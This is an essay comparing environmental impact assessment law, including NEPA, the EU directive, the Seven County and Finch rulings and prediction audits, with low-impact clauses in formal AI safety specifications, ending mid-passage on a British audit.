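# Environmental impact assessment as a precedent for low-impact clauses in AI safety specifications

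## Effects outside the model, and how environmental assessment works

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a procedure in which the planners of a project predict and report its likely environmental effects before an authority decides whether to approve it. It began in 1970 with the US National Environmental Policy Act. *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) traces the law to a recognition in the late 1960s that the government was causing some of the country's serious environmental problems. Federal agencies were building dams, highways and power facilities, and their missions did not require them to account for the harm. By the early 1990s, more than 40 countries had EIA programs.

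The problem behind the law is general. A plan can pass a check against the planner's description of the world and still cause harm through something the description leaves out. A highway engineer of the 1960s might have included traffic, soil and cost in his calculations but not wetlands. Some AI safety researchers now face a sharper form of this problem, because they hope to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, and a proof covers only what is in the model of the world it uses. One possible remedy is a low-impact clause, a rule that limits how much the system may change the world at all, in the hope of covering effects that nobody thought to list.

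EIA is an older rule that people have worked with for half a century, but it is only partly comparable to a low-impact clause. Assessment law mostly requires disclosure. Planners must look for a project's effects and report them, and the authority may then approve the project anyway, whereas a safety specification sets a hard limit on them. The history of EIA is therefore fairly good evidence on whether people find the effects they are supposed to look for, and weaker evidence on what a hard limit does once they have found them.

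### An invented quarry

Laws differ from country to country, but the order of the steps is much the same. The voluntary guidelines in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Impact assessment* follow what the treaty's parties call the internationally accepted sequence. The UN Environment Programme's *Assessing Environmental Impacts* (2018), a review of national legislation, covers nearly the same steps.

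In a hypothetical case, a company wants to dig limestone from 24 hectares of hillside. The pit will reach below the water table, so pumps must run to keep it dry. Four kilometres away, on the far side of the hill, a spring feeds a small fen with a rare snail in it. Nobody knows that water reaches the spring through a fissure close to the planned pit. If the pumps run for long enough, the fen will dry out.

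The authority first decides whether the quarry needs an assessment. This is screening, and countries do it with lists of project types, maps of sensitive areas, expert judgement or some mix of them. Suppose that the national list requires an assessment for quarries above 25 hectares. A 24-hectare quarry could then be exempt. In the *Generalised EIA Process Flowchart* from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the "No EIA" exit comes at screening, before any analysis of impacts. The Convention on Biological Diversity guidelines recognise a weakness in such lists, which is that the same project can do very different harm in different places, and a list of project types takes no account of the place. A hectare of quarry in solid granite counts for as much as a hectare in limestone full of cracks. A map of sensitive areas would do better, provided that it includes the fen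 and that somebody checks as far as four kilometres from the quarry. The guidelines describe the process of setting the size threshold as partly technical and partly political.

Suppose the authority is unsure, orders a short initial examination, and then requires a full assessment based on the result. The next step is scoping, which decides which effects, places and years the study will cover. Specialists, officials and residents give their views. The residents worry about dust, blasting and trucks, so the terms of reference (the written instructions for the study) cover these, plus groundwater within one kilometre of the pit for the twenty years of digging. They leave out the fen. An omission at scoping is harder to repair than most because the main check on the study is a later review of the finished report against those same terms of reference. A report that doesn't mention the fen can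 pass as complete unless a member of the public happens to raise it.

Some real reports set boundaries this narrow. In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020) reviewed about ten recent environmental impact statements (EISs, the written reports from full assessments) from each of seven jurisdictions. For nine mining projects at risk of leaking acid water, they compared how many years after closure the EIS covered with how many years researchers had recorded such leaks at other mines. Few of the mining EISs covered a long enough period to be cautious about water. The team also compared study areas with the published ranges of the animals being assessed, and concluded that EISs should be more open about the spatial scale they use.

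The company's consultants need a baseline against which to measure change. They log water levels for one summer, which happens to be dry, so a later fall will look small. An older quarry to the north has been pumping for ten years and has already lowered the water table. Because the consultants start from today's levels, they omit that loss and count only the further drop the new quarry causes. They could instead use a forecast of what would happen without the new quarry as the baseline, but that forecast would have its own gaps.

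The prediction step uses a model in the narrow sense. The consultants' hydrologist assumes that the limestone is uniformly porous, and her computer model predicts that the water table will drop in a cone around the pit, with no change beyond 900 metres. The fissure is an omitted variable, a feature of the real world that the model does not represent, so no number of runs would reveal it. Readers of the EIS would also have trouble noticing the omission. Drawing on earlier surveys, Ortolano and Shepherd report that specialists rely heavily on professional judgement, that their predictions are often too vague to validate, and that EISs contain so little about models and their assumptions that outsiders cannot readily trace the errors. If the only prediction in the EIS is that groundwater near the site might fall somewhat, no later measurement can prove it wrong.

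The consultants must also look at cumulative effects, meaning the combined effects of the quarry and other past, present and foreseeable future activities. Here those activities are the older quarry, a dozen farm wells and a housing estate the town is planning. The fen might survive any one of these but not all of them together. Few of the reports that Singh and colleagues read meaningfully addressed the different ways such effects can interact.

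Suppose the hydrologist does notice one problem, a likely loss of flow in a stream beside the pit, and the company promises to pump clean water back into the stream "where feasible". This is mitigation, a measure that a developer promises in order to avoid, reduce or make up for an effect. Ortolano and Shepherd rank its forms from best to worst: dropping the damaging part of a project, scaling it down or redesigning it, repairing the damage, and creating or buying a similar habitat elsewhere. In the case studies they drew on, proposals for mitigation were the most common benefit of an EIA, because consultants often began after the sponsor had made the important decisions and little else could be changed. When they wrote, few EIA programs required anyone to carry the measures out.

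Consultants count promised mitigation before anyone has carried it out, because they judge only the residual impact, the part they expect to remain after mitigation. Singh and colleagues found that environmental impact statements (EISs) often presented mitigation measures as effective without a transparent justification. They also classed wording such as "where feasible" and "if practical" as vague enough to leave the promise ambiguous. An effect can therefore be left out of the report at this stage even though nobody has reduced it.

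Assessors then judge whether each remaining effect is significant, meaning large or serious enough to matter for the decision. The consultants find that the stream varies more between wet and dry years than the pumps will ever make it vary, so they write "not significant", and they may well be right. In the sample that Singh and colleagues studied, assessors overwhelmingly relied on professional judgement to decide significance and explained little of their reasoning. They found few significant effects in any jurisdiction. Singh and colleagues offer two explanations, both consistent with the low count. Developers may really be designing the harm out of their projects, or the methods may make a finding of significance less likely.

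Replacing judgement with a formula also causes problems. Ortolano and Shepherd describe how assessors of a proposed dam on the Liwu River in Taiwan gave the loss of a treasured landscape a numerical rating, which opponents ridiculed. After a second, independent EIA and a reassessment of the dam's economics, the authorities halted the project and made the area a national park.

After receiving the EIS, the authority approves the quarry, refuses it or attaches conditions. If it refuses, the company can redesign the project and apply again. Because EIA requires disclosure but doesn't prohibit harm, the authority could weigh the snail against jobs and road stone and let the digging start, even if the report had a full chapter on the fen. Ortolano and Shepherd argue that decisions on large projects do not follow the science in the orderly way that textbooks describe, and that agency and corporate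 power and interest-group politics influence them. They still think EIA has some value. An evaluation of the Dutch system, for instance, credited it with the withdrawal of unsound projects and with better choices of site.

The last step is follow-up. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity guidelines, monitoring is partly meant to find unpredicted effects and failed mitigation in time to address them. The company drills monitoring wells within a kilometre of the pit, where the model shows the water falling, and every well reads as predicted. Meanwhile, the fen on the other side of the hill dries out over six summers. A botanist notices but has no particular reason to connect the change to a quarry.

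Only the fissure was purely a gap in knowledge. In the other cases, somebody knew enough to ask about the effect, or could easily have found out, but they could set it aside under the procedure by using a threshold, a boundary on a map, a convenient starting year, an untested promise or a judgement that the effect was too small. This matters for AI safety because better models would help fill gaps in knowledge but would do much less to stop people from setting aside effects they could have examined.

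### A proof about a model, and a clause for what it omits

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches, introduced in 2024, to building AI systems with high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. It has three core components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

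The proof holds only relative to the world model. Suppose an AI system runs the quarry's pumps under a specification that the stream must never fall below a certain flow, and its world model treats the limestone as uniform, as the hydrologist did. The verifier correctly proves that the stream will stay above the limit, but the fen still dries out. An auditor could check the certificate line by line and find no mistake, because the theorem is about the hill in the model. A designer might give the world model a range of possible rock structures with a probability for each, which would help with fissures that somebody suspects but not with a kind of connection that nobody has thought of.

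The specification mentions the stream but not the fen. Separately, the world model omits the fissure. A designer can fix the specification by adding the fen, but would then have to add everything else worth protecting. Guaranteed safe AI, as its proponents define it, requires a specification of acceptable effects but not a low-impact clause. The idea of limiting impact in general comes from a separate line of work.

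Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), describes a hypothetical AI agent that tries to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. If told to paint all cars pink, such an agent would not use self-replicating machines that keep replicating after the cars are painted. The argument for a general limit is that any list of forbidden effects is long, every entry depends on human values, and one missing entry may lead to catastrophe. A list also goes out of date when the system gains the ability to affect new things. "Have fewer side effects" might be simpler and so easier to teach. The article presents this as a hope, and notes that nobody yet knew how to state the idea compactly in formal terms.

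Put into a safety specification, the idea becomes a low-impact clause: a catch-all constraint that limits how far an AI system may change the world relative to a baseline. For the pumps it would require, roughly, that everything apart from the dry pit stay close to where it would have been with the pumps off. (The exemption for the pit is harder to write than it looks. A dry pit has consequences too, and someone has to decide which of them count as part of the job.)

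In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the proposals, Naiff and Goel (2023) define a low-impact action in everyday terms as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise happen. To apply this definition, a system needs a default world for comparison, a measure of impact and a model that predicts the effects of its actions. These correspond to baseline, significance and prediction in environmental assessment. Choosing the measure also takes judgement, as it does in environmental assessment, because every action moves vast numbers of atoms and the measure has to pick out the changes that people care about. Naiff and Goel give the example of a system which calculates that it has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. If impact were measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial compared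 with that shift.

Omitted variables are a concern mainly in the prediction model. If the clause applies to predicted effects and the world model omits the fissure, the predicted change at the fen is zero and the pumps satisfy the clause. The Arbital article raises a related worry that a system with a small causal model would predict that most of its actions leave most of the world unaffected, and would seem to keep its impact low as long as its model stayed small.

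A low-impact clause can still somewhat reduce effects outside the model, but only indirectly. A plan that moves less water in the model will probably also move less water through cracks that nobody has mapped. The clause helps in this way only to the extent that plans with small modelled effects tend to have small unmodelled ones. Relying on that tendency is an empirical bet. Environmental regulators made a similar one when they set size thresholds for screening, assuming that a small project does little harm of any kind. The hypothetical 24-hectare quarry is a counterexample to that assumption, though not evidence of how often it fails in practice.

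## What the laws ask for, and where courts stop the chain of effects

Environmental impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. The law's main requirement is that the responsible official write a detailed statement before any major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The original text required the statement to cover "the environmental impact of the proposed action", but did not list which harms counted or limit how far away or how far in the future they could occur. The statement also had to cover unavoidable harm, alternatives, and any resources the project would permanently use up.

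A neighbouring clause of the Act orders agencies to develop methods for giving "presently unquantified environmental amenities and values" appropriate consideration in decisions (reprinted in the Bipartisan Policy Center's marked-up copy, 2025). This is probably the nearest the Act comes to a rule about omitted variables. It covers things that somebody already values but cannot yet measure, which is a smaller class than things nobody has thought of.

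Because the duty is so open, regulators, judges and Congress have all tried to set its limits, mostly by deciding which effects a project causes. Much of the dispute has been over foreseeable effects, such as the burning of oil from a new well.

### The definitions of 1978

NEPA also created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small White House office, which issued regulations for all federal agencies in November 1978. The council presented some of the requirements as routine administrative changes (Federal Register, 1978). Agencies had to summarise their environmental impact statements, could share them with state governments, and had to use common terms instead of inventing their own.

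The definitions had larger consequences. Direct effects were those that a project causes at the same time and place. Indirect effects came later or farther away but were "still reasonably foreseeable". The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which still carried the text three decades later, defined a cumulative impact as the project's own impact added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whether by a federal agency, another public body or a private person. An assessment of the invented quarry from the previous section would therefore have had to include the effects of the older quarry, the farm wells and the planned housing estate, although the company controlled none of them.

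The regulations also defined "significantly", the test for whether an agency must prepare a full statement. Agencies had to consider context and intensity. Context meant the setting in which they judged the effect, such as a locality, a region or society as a whole. Intensity meant the severity of the effect, and the council listed ten factors to consider, including public health, endangered species and proximity to wetlands or historic sites.

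Some of the ten factors covered effects that an ordinary calculation would miss. Agencies had to consider how far the possible effects were "highly uncertain or involve unique or unknown risks", whether the decision would set a precedent for later ones, and whether the action was related to others that were individually insignificant but significant together. They could not avoid a finding of significance by calling an action temporary or splitting it into small parts.

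The item on uncertainty reversed the usual incentive. A hydrologist who doesn't know whether the limestone has fissures would normally assume it has none and report no effect, but under the 1978 test her ignorance counted towards significance. For this to work, she had to recognise her ignorance and write it down. The regulations also had no formula for weighing the ten items against each other. An agency could go through the whole list and still conclude that nothing on it mattered much.

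### A duty to analyse the worst case

A 1978 clause required more when an agency lacked information about possible harm and could not get it, either because the cost was exorbitant or because nobody knew how. The agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how likely that case was.

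Courts enforced the clause. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court faulted the Army Corps of Engineers for not analysing the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in the bay when it reviewed a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas. Another appeals court applied the duty to herbicide spraying on federal forest land in Oregon. The Bureau of Land Management thought the chemicals were safe at the doses people would receive. Because scientists disagreed about whether a cancer-causing chemical has any safe dose, the court required the bureau to analyse the effects if those doses were unsafe.

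CEQ replaced the clause in 1986, arguing that worst-case analysis led to "endless hypothesis and speculation" and that a discussion of the harms most relevant to the decision would serve readers and officials better. This argument has some merit, because a worst case has no natural stopping point. If an agency analyzes the loss of one tanker's cargo, an opponent can ask about two tankers, or two tankers during a hurricane. An agency that has to describe such cases in detail may spend less effort on the likelier harm, and its readers may remember the catastrophe but forget its stated probability.

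Under the new rule, an agency had to state that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the foreseeable harm using generally accepted methods. It still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and not based on "pure conjecture".

So agencies probably still had to analyze the tanker spill after the change, because oil spills are well studied. The council removed the duty to reason about harm for which there was not yet any evidence. That duty was the part of the old clause closest to a catch-all constraint, a general rule for effects that nobody has listed or modeled. Even the old clause was only a partial catch-all, because it applied only when an agency knew it lacked some information. It could cover a suspected fissure but would have missed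 one that nobody suspected.

The Supreme Court settled the rest of the question in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, near the winter range and migration route of a large herd of mule deer. The state's game department feared that the herd could shrink by half, far more than the Forest Service expected. An appeals court held that the Forest Service had to analyse the worst case, because it read the 1978 clause as only writing down what NEPA already required. It also wanted a fully developed mitigation plan.

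The justices rejected both demands. They held that NEPA did not require a worst-case analysis, so the council had been free to withdraw its own requirement for one. The Act also did not require an agency to carry out mitigation, or even to have a finished mitigation plan. In the Court's words, NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency could accept the loss of half the herd if it had properly considered that possibility.

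### How Europe words the same duty

The European Union's 1985 EIA Directive, substantially revised in 2014, is longer and more explicit than NEPA. Authorities must identify, describe and assess the "direct and indirect significant effects" of a project on people, biodiversity, land, soil, water, air, climate, material assets, cultural heritage and landscape, and on the interaction between these. An annex adds that the description should cover secondary, cumulative, transboundary, short-term, medium-term and long-term effects, whether permanent or temporary. The developer must disclose gaps in knowledge and the main uncertainties. Since 2014 the assessment has also had to cover the project's vulnerability to major accidents and disasters, though not as a worst-case analysis.

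The European wording is narrower on one point. The annex covers cumulative effects with "other existing and/or approved projects", while the American definition of 1978 also included foreseeable future actions that had not yet been approved. The housing estate that the town near the quarry is still planning would count under the American wording but might not under the European one.

Longer lists do not settle what "indirect" means. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly answered that question in 2008, when it ruled on works at Liège airport. It held that an assessment of construction must cover the use of what is built, which in that case meant more flights. The ruling left open how far an assessment must follow the goods that come out of a finished installation.

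Under NEPA and the EIA Directive, disputes over causation concern what an authority must find out and publish before it decides. Firm limits on harm come mostly from other laws, such as the EU's Habitats Directive for protected sites.

### An 88-mile railway

The Uinta Basin in north-eastern Utah produces a waxy crude oil and has no railway. According to the law firm Fredrikson, a coalition of seven Utah counties applied to the US Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, to build one. Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* puts the planned line at 88 miles. The line would connect the basin to the national network so that oil trains could reach refineries, many of them on the Gulf Coast. The board wrote an EIS of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in 2021. The EIS covered the railway's own effects at length, but mentioned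 the extra drilling in the basin and the extra processing at refineries without fully analysing them.

Eagle County, Colorado, through which the trains would run, sued together with environmental groups. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with them in 2023. It reasoned that the board had to analyse the increased drilling and refining because they were foreseeable results of a railway built mainly to carry oil.

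The Supreme Court reversed that judgment on 29 May 2025, with all eight participating justices agreeing on the outcome. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the appeals court had failed to give the board the substantial deference due in NEPA cases and had misread the Act as requiring analysis of upstream and downstream projects "separate in time or place" from the railway.

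Deference means that a judge accepts a reasonable line drawn by the agency, even if she would have drawn it elsewhere. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote for the majority, told courts to leave alone an agency's many choices about which effects to study and how deeply, if those choices fall within what Linklaters quotes as a "broad zone of reasonableness". E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews* quotes his description of the Act as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He also said that a flawed EIS doesn't always require a court to cancel the approval.

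The other ground is NEPA's text, which refers to effects of "the proposed action", in this case a railway. E&E News' *The Supreme Court goes after NEPA* quotes Kavanaugh's conclusion that an agency "need not consider every conceivable environmental consequence", only those for which its decision would be at least partly "responsible". He granted that the effects of a separate project may be perfectly foreseeable, but in his view the agency still doesn't have to consider them, especially when it has no authority over that project.

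Kavanaugh said that NEPA may cover effects outside the project site, such as polluted run-off that harms fish many miles down a river, or emissions that drift downwind. He contrasted these with a housing development that somebody might one day build near a new highway. The run-off reaches the fish without any further human decision, while the housing needs a developer, a separate plan and usually a separate permit. On this reasoning, the assessment still covers the fen four kilometres from the quarry, because the pumps would affect the snail through rock and water alone.

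Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. She relied on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), which held, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* puts it, that an agency need not analyse effects it has no authority to prevent. In that case, the president had decided to admit Mexican trucks, and the agency writing the safety rules had no power to keep them out. Sotomayor thought the railway board was in the same position, since it could not lawfully reject a railway because of what others would do with the freight. In a passage Fredrikson quotes, she wrote that the result "follows inexorably from our precedent", and she saw no need for the broader statements about separate projects and deference.

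The opinions differ in what they would require of an agency that can reject a project because of downstream harm. The concurrence would still require the agency to study that harm, while under the majority's reasoning it could often decline to do so because the harm comes from someone else's project.

### An oil well in Surrey

A year earlier the UK Supreme Court had ruled on a company's plan to expand an oil site at Horse Hill in Surrey, England, and pump about 3.3 million tonnes of crude over some twenty years. At the scoping stage the county council had asked for an assessment of the oil's global warming potential. The company assessed only the greenhouse gases that would be released within the site boundary, about 140,000 tonnes over the life of the project. Burning the oil would release more than 10 million tonnes. The council accepted the narrower assessment and granted permission in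 2019, and a local campaigner, Sarah Finch, challenged the decision.

Sarah Finch won her challenge to an oil project in the UK Supreme Court by three votes to two in June 2024. Under the British law implementing the EIA Directive, the court had to decide whether emissions from burning the oil were "indirect effects" of the project. Everyone in the case agreed that if the company extracted the oil, somebody would refine and burn it. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, held that because this was inevitable, extraction caused the emissions on any ordinary understanding of cause. He held that the refining step did not change this, and neither did distance, since a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it enters the air.

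Leggatt also said where the chain would end. Steel goes into many products, so an assessor of a steelworks might reasonably decide that the emissions from every future car and aircraft cannot be meaningfully estimated. Most crude oil is burned, and anyone can estimate its emissions by multiplying the quantity by a standard factor. His limit therefore depends partly on what can be known, since an authority follows the chain only as far as it can say what will happen without guessing.

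A majority of the Court of Appeal had treated the question as one on which planning authorities could reasonably differ. Leggatt disagreed, because two councils could then look at identical wells and reach opposite conclusions about whether emissions from burning the oil were effects of extracting it. He differs most from Kavanaugh on this point, since Kavanaugh lets the agency decide where to draw the line, within wide limits, while Leggatt treated it in this case as a question of law with one right answer.

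Lord Sales, dissenting with Lord Richards, thought the emissions belonged to the activities of whoever refined and burned the fuel. He also thought a county council was badly placed to judge them, because national policy should settle how much oil a country produces and how fast it stops, and an assessment of one well gives a local planning committee little it can use.

The majority's reading spread quickly. Within eight months, British courts had overturned the permission for a new coal mine at Whitehaven and ruled that the consents for the Rosebank and Jackdaw offshore fields were unlawful. In the offshore cases, the judge let the developers continue some work while ministers reconsidered. In May 2025, eight days before the American ruling, the EFTA Court, which interprets European single-market law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gave its opinion on three Norwegian oil and gas fields.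 It held that emissions from burning fuel that a producer sells to others are effects of the project under the EIA Directive.

Two other international courts addressed the point that year with less direct force. In its July advisory opinion on climate change, which isn't binding in the way a judgment is, the International Court of Justice held that states have a duty to assess activities that risk significant harm to the climate. It mentioned possible downstream effects as something an assessment of an individual activity might cover. In October the European Court of Human Rights decided a complaint about Norwegian exploration licences in the Barents Sea. It found no violation, because Norway could defer the full assessment until a company applied to produce oil. But it said that full assessment must include an estimate of the emissions from burning the fuel at home and abroad.

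### One barrel under both rules

The Horse Hill totals come to roughly 24 million barrels of oil. Per barrel, emissions inside the site boundary are about 6 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, and emissions from burning the oil are more than 400 kilograms.

Suppose a barrel of crude oil leaves Utah by rail. The railway board counts the diesel the locomotive burns, the noise, the wetlands under the track and the risk of a derailment, but it need not count the drilling. If the well is on federal land, another agency will review it, but a well on private land may need only a state permit and no review under NEPA. A Gulf Coast refinery that already has its permits can often take the new crude without a fresh federal review. No agency reviews the driver's use of the fuel. Every official may have followed the law without any of their reports listing the 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide as an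 effect.

In Surrey, the first report must include the same barrel's 400 kilograms, because the project is to extract oil that is known to be burned later. The council may still approve the well, but it must take the larger figure into account.

Part of the contrast comes from the facts and would disappear if the courts swapped cases. Under Leggatt's test, the emissions would not automatically count as effects of the railway. Trucks already take some oil out of the basin, so an assessor would first have to estimate how much of the railway's freight would otherwise have stayed in the ground. Sotomayor's reason for excusing the railway board would not excuse Surrey, because a council can refuse a well on climate grounds. Kavanaugh's reason might, because the refinery is a separate project run by someone else. The remaining disagreement is therefore over cases in which the authority has the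 power to refuse, the effect is close to certain, and another person's decision comes between the approval and the effect.

The better argument for the American rule is that an agency may be unable to act on the information. If a railway regulator cannot reject a line because of the oil it would carry, a long chapter on refineries will not change its decision, but a missing paragraph in that chapter can give opponents grounds for a lawsuit. Two attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for property rights, make a similar argument in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). They say that lower courts long enforced NEPA much more zealously than the Supreme Court had asked, at a cost to the economy. Another problem is that if the well, the railway, the refinery and the filling station all report the full 400 kilograms, a reader who adds up the reports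 will count the barrel four times.

The strongest argument for the European rule is that the effects left out can be both large and certain. At Horse Hill the developer's boundary excluded some 98 or 99 percent of the emissions, which were no harder to calculate than the ones he reported. Splitting responsibility among agencies is safe only if someone is responsible for the remainder, and often no one is responsible for the burning of fuel. A careful reader can correct double counting from the published reports, but an omission is harder to correct because the figure isn't there. Including the emissions requires only a calculation and a public argument, since the authority can still approve the project.

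That argument seems stronger than its rival where the authority can refuse the project, and weaker where it cannot. However, it does not account for substitution. If Surrey's oil stayed in the ground, other producers would probably sell somewhat more, so the project's net effect on emissions is smaller than 10 million tonnes, though very unlikely to be zero. A developer can make that point in the assessment and defend it with evidence. But Leggatt would not accept an unproved assumption of perfect substitution as a reason to leave the emissions out.

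Substitution turns the question of cause into a question about the baseline, and low-impact clauses for AI systems raise the same difficulty. Naiff and Goel's review gives an everyday definition of low impact as a small difference compared with what would otherwise happen. Lawyers call this comparison a "but for" test, under which an effect belongs to an action if it would not have happened but for the action. American regulators and judges have rejected that test as too broad, because almost everything that follows from a railway would not have happened without it. A clause built on the test would hold an AI system responsible for every later choice that people make because of what it did. It would also excuse the system for a harm that somebody else would otherwise have caused. A designer who writes such a clause is choosing both results, which may be acceptable.

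### Two words that changed direction

Both sides of these disputes use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable." In 1978 it meant that late or distant effects still counted if a sensible person could foresee them. By 2023 it had become a limit on which effects counted.

The shift began in 2020, when the first Trump administration rewrote the CEQ regulations. Under the new rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a "but for" relationship was insufficient, and agencies should generally not consider effects that were "remote in time, geographically remote, or the product of a lengthy causal chain". The rule also explicitly repealed the 1978 definition of cumulative impact. The Biden administration restored the older categories in 2022.

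Congress then amended the Act itself in June 2023, as part of a federal debt ceiling deal. Officials now had to report the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of a proposed action, instead of "the environmental impact of the proposed action". The law firm Van Ness Feldman traced the change to the 2020 rule but judged that it did not go as far, because Congress left out the rule's requirement of a close causal relationship. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), which campaigns against regulation, went further. It argued that the new words brought in proximate cause, the doctrine in accident law that limits a careless person's liability to the kinds of injury they could have foreseen, and that agencies could now use it to exclude upstream and downstream effects.

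The milder reading has some historical support, because CEQ had used the phrase since 1986 to include improbable catastrophes. The dispute matters less after *Seven County*, where the majority did not require the review to cover the oil wells and refineries, even though it accepted that their effects might be foreseeable.

### The law in late 2026

The 1978 definitions no longer bind federal agencies. In November 2024 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington stated that CEQ had never had the authority to issue binding regulations. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them on his first day back in office, and CEQ withdrew all of them effective April 2025, including the context-and-intensity test and the 1986 rule on missing information. California's transport department, Caltrans, still keeps its old *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* online because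 parts of it remain useful under the state's own assessment law, with a notice that the federal regulations "have been repealed".

Agencies now follow the Act and their own procedures. CEQ advised them in February 2025 that NEPA doesn't use the term "cumulative effects", and that they should consider reasonably foreseeable effects whether or not anyone would call them cumulative. Several large departments rewrote their procedures that summer along broadly these lines. The change doesn't forbid agencies from considering cumulative effects, but it removes the instruction to add a project's effects to those of what others have done and will do. An agency that looks only for effects "of the proposed action" can treat the older quarry's ten years of pumping as background. Some agencies want to go further. The National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* (2026) reports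 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026 to limit its reviews to effects within its own substantive authority.

Courts have found some limits to the new deference. The federal government wanted to rebuild a public golf course in Washington, D.C., and had divided the work into two projects. It considered each small enough for a categorical exclusion, an exemption for routine types of action. Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026) reports that a district court provisionally stopped the work on 26 October. The judge rejected the argument that *Seven County* had abolished challenges to project splitting. The judge also thought that deference probably does not extend to the use of exclusions, because whether one applies is a legal question that the agency answers before any environmental review.

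The effects an agency must examine depend on how its project is described. A ruling from Hawaii on 16 November illustrates this, although it came under the Endangered Species Act, which has its own rules. The government planned to sell leases for deep-sea mining near American Samoa and had examined only the preliminary surveys that the leases would at first allow. Nossaman's *Court Rejects Narrow “Agency Action” Definition Under The ESA* (2026) reports that the court treated the action as running from the lease through to production, and held that the wildlife agency could not "blindly accept" a narrower description. If an agency could define its project as narrowly as it liked, it would rarely need a causation doctrine to exclude later effects.

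The SPEED Act, a bill that passed the House in 2025 but did not become law, would have gone further than *Seven County*, in which the Supreme Court said that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. Under the clause printed in a report of the U.S. House of Representatives, an agency "may not consider" effects that are speculative, attenuated, or separate in time or place from the project. Representative Diana DeGette of Colorado proposed the opposite in her *Amendment to H.R. 4776, as Reported*, which would have required agencies to consider "direct, indirect, and cumulative effects".

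The bill that did pass is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate approved it 62 to 33 (Associated Press, *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews*, 2026), and the House approved it 249 to 176 (RTTNews, *Congress Passes Key Energy And Permitting Reform Bill*, 2026). The president signed it on 3 December 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 3 December 2026). Supporters point to power lines and plants that can wait a decade for permission.

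Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026) reports that the Act describes NEPA as procedural and informational, writes into law the deference to agencies set out in *Seven County*, and gives the lead agency a greater role in defining the reasonably foreseeable effects within its jurisdiction. Agencies will so have more say over where the chain of effects stops, and courts will have less room to disagree.

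Remedies change even more. A court that finds a NEPA violation can generally only send the matter back to the agency, which has up to 180 days to repair its analysis. Meanwhile, the approval stays in force and construction can continue. To stop work during that time, a challenger generally has to show that the project probably breaks some other federal law.

Opponents think this would end NEPA as an enforceable duty. Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues (2026) objected in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from law professors to the House, that developers could still build projects approved in violation of the law. They also questioned the need for haste, since the median time to complete an environmental impact statement had already fallen to 2.2 years in 2024, 28 percent shorter than in 2020. Bookbinder (2026) concluded in *Bipartisan American Affordability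 and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the bill, that the new judicial review rules would make whatever was left of NEPA unenforceable.

Bookbinder was less worried about the deadline for lawsuits, which falls from six years to 150 days. He argued that people who have taken part in a review soon know whether they want to sue, and that a petition to an appeals court can be a single page. That is fair for effects that somebody raised during the review, but it doesn't help with effects that nobody noticed. Under the Act, a challenger must generally have described the problem in a detailed comment during the review, if the agency invited comments, and must allege direct harm. If the invented quarry had needed a federal permit, the botanist who watched the fen dry out over six summers would have made no such comment, and her 150 days would have run out before the first summer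 ended.

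## Audits that compared predicted effects with what happened

An environmental impact statement contains dozens of predictions, which researchers can check once the dam or road is built. They call this a prediction audit. The auditor lists the predictions, discards those that no observation could contradict, and compares the rest with monitoring data. The result often depends more on how the auditor handles the untestable predictions than on the comparison.

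### Four projects in Britain

A team at Aberdeen University ran an early audit of four British projects: the oil terminals at Sullom Voe and Flotta, the Redcar steelworks and the Cow Green reservoir. Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson describe the method in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), a volume of conference papers.

The team counted a statement as a prediction only if it said, with some degree of probability, that the project would or would not change the environment. An estimate of the pollutants in a plant's waste water qualified only if the writers also said how the pollutants would affect the water outside. The team also left out remarks about what similar projects had done elsewhere, and effects on health, transport and the local economy. Then it dropped the predictions it considered too "woolly" to test. These included a warning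 that a major oil spill would have "potentially disastrous effects on fish spawning areas" and a statement that there was little likelihood of objectionable smells reaching local people, both of which would be hard to disprove by measurement.

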